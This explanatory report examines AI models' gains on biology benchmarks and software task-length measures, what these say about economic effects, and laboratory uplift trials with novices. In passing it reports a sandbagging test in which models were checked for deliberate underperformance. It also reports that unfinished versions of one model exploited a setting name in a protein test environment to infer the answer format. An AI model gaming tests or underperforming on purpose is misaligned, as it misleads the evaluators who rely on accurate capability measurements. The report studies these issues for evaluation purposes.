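# AI progress on biology tests and software task length, and what it says about the timing of economic effects

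## What do the two trends measure, and what counts as economic impact?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, computer code or commands for other programs. They now outscore human specialists on many written biology tests. The best models of 2019 could complete software tasks that take a programmer a few seconds, and the best models of late 2026 can complete ones that take several days.

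Reflection, a company that lets others download its models, published a recent example of the biology result in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company's own figures show a score of 52% on a virology test on which human experts scored 21.1%. They also show that all 13 models in its comparison beat the expert reference score of 31% on a test about pathogens.

The software figures come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) could complete tasks that take people two seconds, and its o3 (2025) tasks that take 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on reporting by The Information, says that METR published an update in November 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra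 handles tasks that take a person about a work week.

If models outscore specialists and can do days of programming, large economic effects may be close, depending on what the two trends measure and which economic effect is meant. Investors take this possibility seriously, and people on Wall Street study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

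### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The *expert baseline* is the score that human specialists reached on the same benchmark, which was 21.1% on the virology test. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the top scores are so close to its practical ceiling that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. A model can outscore the experts long before saturation. A model that scores 52% on the virology test is far above the expert baseline but still misses almost half of the marks, so researchers can keep using the test to rank models for some time.

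A written test requires only an answer. Longer work needs an *agent*, a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a code editor, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that METR predicts it will complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR pays people to do the tasks and fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the human hours describe how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

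Kwa and colleagues used only *verifiable tasks*, meaning that a computer can quickly check whether the agent succeeded, for example by running tests on its code. The choice of a new research direction can be checked only very slowly, if at all. Checks are also needed for training, because developers improve models by rewarding them for correct results, a method called reinforcement learning. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that progress had sped up on three of four measures. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warned that work which is harder to check may not have seen the same gain.

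One of those measures is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam repeats a rule of thumb that links the index to task length: among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

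### Why a percentage flattens and a task length need not

The most familiar case of saturation is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from genetics to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3, the best model when researchers published the exam in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have since stopped reporting the score.

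One interval brought more than 42 points and the next brought fewer than four. Gains can shrink this way even when models improve steadily, because a score cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a model's odds of answering a typical question correctly start even and double every year. Its yearly scores would be 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The yearly gain falls from 17 points to 3, although the odds improve at a constant rate. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 100% after three years, when the true figure is 89%.

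Researchers respond to saturation with a harder test. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote *Humanity's Last Exam*. The top model score was 13.4% at the exam's release in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026. But as Lee points out, nobody can say how much harder the new exam is, so the two sets of scores cannot be combined into one long trend. Kwa and colleagues add that test builders often select questions that current models get wrong, which biases the comparison with humans. The written biology tests are also percentage tests and share these limits.

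Task length, unlike a test score, has no upper limit, since a task can take a person a second, an hour or a year. It also allows comparison across generations of models. Lee calculates that GPT-5, at about three hours, could complete tasks 5,400 times as long as GPT-2 could. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Such growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same height, and a straight line is easy to extend. In a calculation they call naive, Kwa and colleagues extended it and found that it reached tasks of more than a working month at some point between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Extrapolations like this can err in either direction. In April 2026, Lee carried the older pace forward and expected week-long tasks some time in 2027, but they came sooner if Faisal's account is right.

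The two trends also use human performance differently. On a biology test, the expert baseline is a single score, and once a model has passed it, the baseline gives little help in interpreting later results. The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, so "twice as long" has a meaning at every point on the chart. However, a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily worth twice as much.

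Task length has no upper limit as a scale, but measuring a model on it requires tasks that are long enough. Lee reports that in the spring of 2026 the longest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved some of the hardest. METR's central estimate for that model was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The uncertainty widened because the model failed too few tasks to show where its ability ended, whereas on a saturated exam scores bunch together. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

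### Four meanings of economic impact

Suppose a customer asks an accounting software firm for a new feature. A programmer writes the code, a colleague reviews it, and the firm tests and releases it. In this invented example, the whole job takes ten hours of labour, four for writing the code and six for everything else.

The narrowest economic impact is faster work on one task. For example, a programmer with an AI assistant might write code in one hour instead of four. Researchers call this gain *uplift*, meaning how much faster or more successful people are with AI than without it. Even uplift is becoming hard to measure. METR notes in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes any measure based on time per task less reliable.

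In a broader sense, economic impact means that the firm produces more. The programmer writes code four times as fast, but the whole job only shrinks from ten hours to seven, so the firm can complete about 43% more features with the same labour. Even if writing the code took no time, the gain would be only 67%. Review, testing and release form a *bottleneck*, a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the overall gain. Even the 43% is optimistic, because it assumes that people can move freely from writing to reviewing. If only two senior engineers may approve changes, and both were already busy before the assistant arrived, finished code waits for approval and the firm releases no more than before. Even if the firm does release more features, its revenue may not rise.

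AI companies' revenue is separate from AI's effect on output. The accounting firm's monthly payment for the assistant is revenue for the AI company and a cost for the firm, whether or not the reviewers keep up. Revenue is evidence of demand, but it can overstate the effect on output while firms are still experimenting, and understate it if the tool costs much less than the time it saves is worth.

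The broadest meaning is a change in national productivity, wages or employment. Economists usually measure productivity as output per hour worked, or as total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Productivity, wages and employment need not move together. If the accounting firm sells the same amount of software with fewer programmers, its productivity rises and programming jobs disappear, but the firm may hire if better software attracts enough new customers. The national effect also depends on the size of the industry. If firms like this one produce 2% of national output, and all of them get the full 43% gain in output from the same labour and equipment, national output makes a one-time rise of a little under 1%. That rise would take more than a year, because *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms and households after it becomes available,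 takes time.

### From a test score to the economy

Both trends measure how well AI performs on tests. For this to affect the economy, better test scores must carry over to real tasks, gains on real tasks must carry over to firms, and gains at firms must carry over to the wider economy. Each step can fail even when the previous one succeeds, so each needs its own evidence.

METR itself describes how its tasks differ from real work. They mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, come with complete instructions and can be scored by a computer. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds from METR's own list of differences that the tasks involve no coordination or competition with other agents, and that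 very few of them penalize mistakes. The accounting programmer deals with both every week, because she has to find out from the customer what the feature is for, and an error in a tax calculation can be costly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that real engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years.

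Naam provides some direct evidence on this link by comparing the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use on their own research work. At 80% success, he gets tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and he calculates that the benchmark trend would predict tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Both ratios need care because he inferred the benchmark side from capability index scores, and he adjusted OpenAI's number upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap also arises because an expert who knows the code finishes sooner than the outsiders METR timed. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore when interpreting a week-long horizon as a week of someone's job.

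Models do worse on work that has no automatic check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The best recent evidence on how gains on individual tasks carry over to a whole firm comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks in 2026. Employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over roughly the same period, the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the ECI (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the employees' answers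 very weak evidence, partly because they put little effort into them, and cautioned that an individual's gain does not equal a speed-up of the whole company.

The 12 and the 1.9 measure different things, so the ratio between them does not measure a bottleneck. Model progress also depends on computing power, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. An AI developer is also an unusual firm to generalise from, because if AI speeds up its research, test scores rise sooner. For the accounting firm, the relevant evidence would be features released, faults reported and software sold, none of which can be measured by timing the programmer as she types.

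Measuring the effect on the whole economy requires national statistics, because one firm's gains may not raise national output. Suppose the accounting firm clears its review queue, releases twice as many features and doubles its sales. If most of the new customers came from a rival with a similar product, national output would hardly change, but a study of the firm alone would find a large effect. It is just as easy to conclude wrongly from flat national figures that AI has not sped up individual work, when a programmer may be writing her code in a quarter of the time.

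## How fast did AI models overtake experts on biology tests?

Biosecurity researcher Lennart Justen recorded much of the early history in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025). He used eight benchmarks to test 27 models that AI companies released between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and April 2025. Three of the benchmarks consist of the biology questions from larger exams: MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search) and WMDP (questions on knowledge that could help someone develop a weapon). In the fourth, PubMedQA, a model reads the abstract of a medical paper and answers a research question with yes, no or maybe. Three more come from LAB-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday research work that the nonprofit FutureHouse published in 2024. They cover finding facts in papers, correcting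 faulty protocols and planning DNA cloning. The eighth is the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test.

A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so Justen ran every model ten times on each benchmark. Over those two and a half years, the top score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the end of the period, scored about twice as high as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on the biology parts of GPQA and WMDP and on LAB-Bench's cloning questions.

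Justen also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before it answers. This often helps in other fields, but on these biology tests it added little over simply asking the question. Scores did typically rise with the extended reasoning built into o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets a model use more computation on each question. These results suggest that the fourfold rise came mainly from better models, and that better prompts would not have raised the 2022 models' scores much.

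The eight benchmarks have very different expert baselines, so Justen put the results on one scale with the formula (model − expert) / (1 − expert), where both scores are fractions of 1. A model that ties with the experts gets 0, a perfect model gets 1, and a model that does worse than the experts gets a negative number. On the full virology test, including images, experts averaged 22.1% and o3 scored 43.8%. That gives o3 (0.438 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221), or about 0.28, which means its score was about 28% of the way from the expert average to a perfect score.

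Which model has the larger lead over experts depends on the scale. On WMDP, experts scored 60% and OpenAI's o1 around 87%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from one of the organisations behind the virology test. o1 therefore covered 0.27 / 0.40, or 0.68, of the gap between the experts' score and 100%, compared with 0.28 for o3 on virology. As a ratio, however, o3's lead is larger, because it doubled the experts' score while o1 beat theirs by less than half. The formula also assumes that 100% is attainable. If one WMDP question in ten had a wrong answer in the key, a model that answered every question correctly would score 90%, and o1 would already have covered nine tenths of the gap between the experts' score and that maximum.

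### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, built the virology test with the Center for AI Safety, and the two published it in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers, 57 virologists helped develop the 322 questions. Many questions came from practical problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and the test's developers wanted questions that a web search would not easily answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's current flagship model, explains that each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and then lists four to ten statements. To get any credit, the test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones.

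For the expert baseline, 36 virologists each answered a set of questions from their own sub-field, with internet access and without any question that they had helped to write or review. They averaged 22.1%. (Reflection's report on its Beam model gives 21.1% for the same test.)

The scoring rule explains much of the specialists' low score. Suppose every question had six statements and a person judged each one independently. Someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would get a whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22). To reach o3's score, a model would have to judge about 87% of the statements correctly. On these assumptions, o3 doubles the specialists' score by making 13 errors per hundred statements instead of 22, which is a real lead but a less dramatic one than "twice as good" suggests.

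The test's builders compared each model with each virologist on that virologist's own questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. AI Frontiers reports that it outscored 67% of the experts, compared with 53% for GPT-4o, 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% for o1 and 95% for o3. Götting and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test, give 94% for o3. The test came out 14 months after Gemini 1.5 Pro was announced, so nobody could have known at the time that the model had passed the median expert.

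In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. It was the second model to do so, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models had gone from the middle of the expert group to the top in about two years.

The comparison favored the virologists in one respect, because they answered questions in their own specialties while the models had to cover the whole field. A single virologist answering all 322 questions would probably have scored below 22%. So the results are good evidence that the best models answer written troubleshooting questions better than individual specialists do, even in the specialists' own areas.

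The evidence is weaker on how far ahead the models are. A model that beats all 36 experts has outscored only those people, each working alone. Laboratory scientists solve hard problems by asking colleagues, and the test has no score for a group that pools its knowledge. Individual expert scores are also noisy because each person answered only part of the test. In an extreme case, one expert outscored GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, another SecureBio benchmark, after answering only two of its 96 questions about very rare knowledge.

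The format also gives more help than a laboratory would, because the explanation is among the statements listed. A virologist whose experiment has failed has to think of the possible causes herself and work out which observations would distinguish them. Trials with people are needed to find out whether a high score translates into better laboratory work.

### Scores in the second half of 2026

The virology score has kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. The model also outscored every human expert on all four of the nonprofit's knowledge benchmarks. In September, OpenAI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had reached 57.8% in SecureBio's tests. The score has risen 14 points in the roughly 17 months since o3, and almost six of those points came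 after April 2026.

Progress on the related tests is less regular. In SecureBio's figures from the same system card, Astra, the newer flagship model, scored 61.6% on World-Class Bio, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. The two models scored within a point of each other on a test about human pathogens.

Refusals make the recent scores harder to interpret. Developers train models to decline some questions that could help someone cause harm, and testers can count a refusal as wrong, count it as right or leave the question out. OpenAI has a private set of 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, where the most common expert answers are right 80% of the time. Astra scored 63.33% (38 of 60) when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong, and 90.00% (54 of 60) when it counted them as right to get a cautious upper limit. The difference implies about 16 refusals. Leaving those questions out, as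 SecureBio does, would give 38 of 44, or 86%. Astra therefore scores below the experts if refusals count as wrong, and above them under the other two methods.

The way refusals are counted also affects the virology test. In OpenAI's run, Astra scored 55.78% with refusals counted as failures and 63.11% with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI notes that Astra refuses more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the largest jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training. Excluding refusals can also distort the score, because the remaining questions may be easier. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen test and still had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5, which answered nearly everything.

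Published reports often lack the details needed to settle this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and found weaknesses common to all of them, including too few examples of the test material and no detailed list of testing conditions.

Experts still score higher on one older test, ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with an error in it and the bad result that follows, and the test-taker has to find the correction. In the multiple-choice version, o3 scored 78% in April 2025 against an expert average of 79%, according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model has to produce the answer itself, and 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience took the new version. OpenAI compares its models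 with the 80th percentile of those scientists, which was 54%, a stricter standard than their average. Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as successes.

The table below shows when models passed the expert baseline on each test. Scores dated 2025 are out of date, because several generations of models have followed. The baselines for MMLU, GPQA and PubMedQA come from the papers that introduced those tests. The MMLU and GPQA baselines cover all subjects on the tests, not just biology.

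| Benchmark | Launch | Expert baseline | Baseline passed | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 2019 | 78% (one annotator) | 2022 | level well below 100% (2025) |
| MMLU | 2020 | 89.8% (estimate, all subjects) | by 2025 | 90.2%, all subjects (GPT-4.1, 2025) |
| GPQA, biology part | 2023 | 65% (all subjects) | by April 2025 | above experts (2025) |
| WMDP, biology part | 2024 | 60% | 2024 | 84.8% on a sample of WMDP (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
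| LAB-Bench, cloning | 2024 | 60% | by April 2025 | above experts (2025) |
| LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 2024 | 79% | one point short in April 2025 | 78% (o3, 2025) |
| ProtocolQA, open answers | 2024 | 54% (80th percentile) | not by September 2026 | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | 22.1% | before launch, by a model of February 2024 | 57.8% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

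Where models overtook experts, they mostly did so within about two years of the test's launch, and on the virology test they did so before it launched. But the human baselines vary in quality. The PubMedQA baseline is a single person's score, which Microsoft's BioGPT beat by 0.2 points in 2022. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) agree that models have passed the human level on the cloning questions, but they repeat an earlier caution about the human testing on those questions.

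The scores above expert level also come from the leading models of the time, and some depend on tools. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model with similar models that anyone can download. All of them scored below the expert baselines on the parts of LAB-Bench it covers, except the questions about scientific papers, where scores rose sharply once the models could search a collection that included the right papers.

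### Why some scores stall below 100%

In Justen's study, scores on PubMedQA and on the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP levelled off well short of 100%. WMDP scores have stayed level since. In September 2026, OpenAI used 400 WMDP questions to test whether models can underperform on purpose. It reported a single figure, 84.8%, for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol under normal instructions. o1 had earlier scored 87%, but the small difference means little because OpenAI's sample may include questions outside biology. The best models of 2024 and 2026 score about the same on WMDP, and two generations from 2026 are level, so the test is saturated.

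Wrong answer keys are part of the explanation. Biology has some of the worst error rates in MMLU. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. The practical ceiling on those questions may therefore be far below the roughly 93% for the whole exam.

Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. In PubMedQA, two careful readers of the same abstract can disagree on whether the evidence amounts to "yes" or "maybe", and the single human annotator matched the official answer only 78% of the time. Careless mistakes can also make the expert baseline too low. GPQA reports that its experts scored 65%, but would have scored 74% without the clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. A model that scored 70% would have beaten the experts only on the uncorrected figure.

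Leaked questions, by contrast, raise scores. Benchmarks circulate on the internet, where developers collect training text, so a model may have seen the questions and answers before the test. It can even learn the errors in the answer key, so a score of 97% on MMLU would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

Test builders keep questions private so that models can't memorise the answers, but even private tests don't stay useful for long. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down protocols that they had used themselves and that are not available online, and then to add realistic mistakes, which produced 156 questions. The 80th percentile score among 12 experts was 36.4%, while Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI believes the test may already be close to saturation and is considering retiring it, along with the 60-question set.

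A private test can leak in other ways. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to pick which of five designed proteins would attach to a target. Exactly one was correct each time, but OpenAI did not tell the models this. Staff found from the records that some unfinished versions of Astra had inferred it from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included the phrase "single_true". Knowing this raises the chance of guessing correctly to one in five. Astra itself scored 0.0%, against 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI is retiring the test.

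OpenAI is also retiring a DNA design test because its answer key consisted of another AI model's predictions. A rising score might have meant only that a model had become better at copying the other model's mistakes.

### What harder tests require, and how fast models solve them

Laurent and colleagues built LABBench2 because models had nearly saturated parts of the original LAB-Bench or had outscored people on them. The original was also easier than real research because it was multiple choice and gave the model the exact figure or DNA sequence it needed. LABBench2 has 1,912 tasks, and most require the model to write its own answer.

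Questions about figures, for example, come in three versions. In the easiest, the model is given the figure and reads a value from it. In the next, it gets the whole paper and has to locate the figure first. In the hardest, it gets only the question and has to find the paper too. Scores fell with each increase in difficulty. Laurent and colleagues found that models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new test across the groups of tasks that both tests share.

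Web search and the ability to run code helped a great deal with papers, patents and clinical trials, but much less with specialised biological databases, where a model must find the right record among many with similar names. The models compared here, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, so the best scores are probably higher now.

Models have made faster progress on BixBench, a data analysis test in which agents write and run their own code to answer questions about real biological data. When FutureHouse and its partners introduced the benchmark in 2025, the leading models answered about 17% of open-answer questions correctly, according to *Speak to a Protein* (2025), which attributes the low score to both weak agents and substantial noise in the benchmark. By September 2026, an agent called Bioinfoysis had answered 169 of 205 questions correctly (82.4%), according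 to its makers' *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026). The second-best system in their comparison was 7.3 points behind.

A rise from 17% to 82% in about a year and a half is very fast, but the two figures may not be strictly comparable. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) explains that BixBench has more than one scoring method. With open answers, a language model compares the agent's answer with an expert's solution. In the multiple-choice version, a second model reads the agent's work and picks an option, so it can be right by guessing.

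The Bioinfoysis figure also comes from the system's own makers. Their report describes LABBench2 as 2,457 multiple-choice questions, which fits the original LAB-Bench but contradicts Laurent and colleagues' description of LABBench2. The BixBench score may still be right, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution, and an independent run would be stronger evidence.

Some of the gain comes from the software around the model. *Speak to a Protein* reports that on BixBench-Verified-50, a smaller version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% in Anthropic's general coding tool and Biomni Lab scored 88.7%. Biomni Lab's developers had tuned its tools and reference library for this kind of analysis. A laboratory that uses a general-purpose assistant is therefore unlikely to match the top score on the leaderboard.

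Newer models do not always do better on specialised data analysis. The company LatchBio tests this skill with SpatialBench, a set of 159 tasks on data that record where in a tissue each gene is active. In LatchBio's *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology*, GPT-5.5 scored 57.65% and its predecessor GPT-5.4 scored 57.44%, though GPT-5.5 took about half the time. LatchBio later found clearer gains. *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.6 points on finding and interpreting genetic variants (about nine of the 118 tasks), and by about 7 points on early drug research and on tracking pathogens through their genomes.

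Another way to make a test harder is to have models predict unpublished laboratory measurements, so they can't look up the answers. One of OpenAI's new tests concerns SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The model sees the effects of about half of 411 small changes on the protein's function, and predicts the rest. The score is the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain. Astra's best result was 0.40, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. That threshold is a judgement about risk, and no expert has taken the test, so the results can't show whether Astra has overtaken experts.

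The largest of the new tests are based on whole studies. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data, research objective and guidance on methods for each of 20 published papers. The agents had to reproduce the papers' intermediate and final results, 138 in all. A computer compared each result with the published one, and biologists helped set how far a result could differ before it lost its main scientific meaning and failed. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

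GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models, reproducing 48% of the results. Three others scored 46% or 47%, but with only 20 tasks, these differences are too small to rank the four models. Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, partly because it saved some results in the wrong format on three tasks. The benchmark therefore also measures how exactly an agent follows instructions about files.

Models did much worse on larger datasets, averaging 37% on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data and 10% on tasks with more than 100. Pass rates were also lowest for the longest chains of analysis. Averaged over all models, they were 30% for results one step from the raw data, 44% for two steps and 24% for three or more. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors have more time to accumulate in large datasets and long chains. That would explain the low scores for three or more steps, but not why models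 did worse at one step than at two.

The individual analyses in the BixBench3 studies resemble the ones that challenged models in the original BixBench a year earlier, and agents now carry out many of them in sequence. But each prompt names the tools, settings and comparisons to use, because a different but equally valid method would produce results that a computer could not match to the published ones. An agent can therefore score well on BixBench3 without deciding which analysis is worth doing.

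## Does a high score on a biology test mean better laboratory work?

An agent that reanalyses a published study starts from data that somebody else collected. Most advances in biology depend on new data from a *wet lab*, where people run experiments on physical samples, and a written test leaves out much of that work.

Suppose a student is growing cells and the culture fails. A test question would tell her that the cells had died, but in the laboratory she first has to notice that something is wrong, and she may not notice until she has already used the cells in another experiment. She also needs steady hands, working equipment and the right materials. *Tacit knowledge* is the part of laboratory skill that people learn through practice and cannot easily write down.

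Waiting for cells to grow also limits how much time an assistant can save. If planning an attempt takes one day and the cells need six days to grow, an assistant that plans instantly shortens each attempt from seven days to six. Even with perfect advice, the student would complete only about 17% more attempts in a year.

Some newer tests come closer to this kind of work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI says everyday results include failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from figures in scientific papers may miss. But a person still does the experiment before the agent starts work. To measure uplift in the laboratory, researchers have to watch people do the work with and without AI.

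### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The nonprofit Active Site ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups took a four-hour course on using language models, then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

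The main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. Members of the AI group did use the models, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' belief in the models' helpfulness fell between the second and eighth weeks.

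The results for individual tasks look better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks after the first into a total of 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

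AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, so tacit knowledge is probably not the whole problem. The models did worse on assembling DNA, which required them to analyse sequences and recommend materials, and they frequently got both wrong. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner, but the requests were correct about as often as the other group's.

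### What a trial of this size can detect

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the result depended on a few people. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

If AI doubled the odds of success, the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would detect such an effect only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would detect it 73% of the time. The team had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. At the planned rate, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it provides little evidence for or against a moderate one.

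The team also pooled all five tasks (the three core ones, an initial exercise in measuring liquids and a final measurement task) in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the central estimate means that about 28% would succeed with AI. The interval runs from 15%, a small loss, to 52%, more than double. The team did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

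The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be elsewhere, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The trial may also understate what AI can do. For example, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might help a model diagnose what went wrong.

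Other studies of hands-on laboratory work are rare, and most are small or short. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Those who could use a reasoning model did somewhat better than those who had only the internet, but ten people are far too few to rule out chance.

### Trials at the computer

AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices used several language models, others used only the internet, and ten alternated between the two. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

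Novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate as novices without it. The paper's headline gives the increase in accuracy as 4.16 times, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one.

However, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. The novices were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. A confident mistake does more harm in a laboratory, where it can waste a week's work, than on a test, where it loses one mark.

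AI helped participants on every benchmark except one, where both groups received the scientific paper on which the task was based. On that benchmark, participants without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, which AI does well.

AI developers have run similar trials before releasing models, though few have published them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's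 trials that year showed notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

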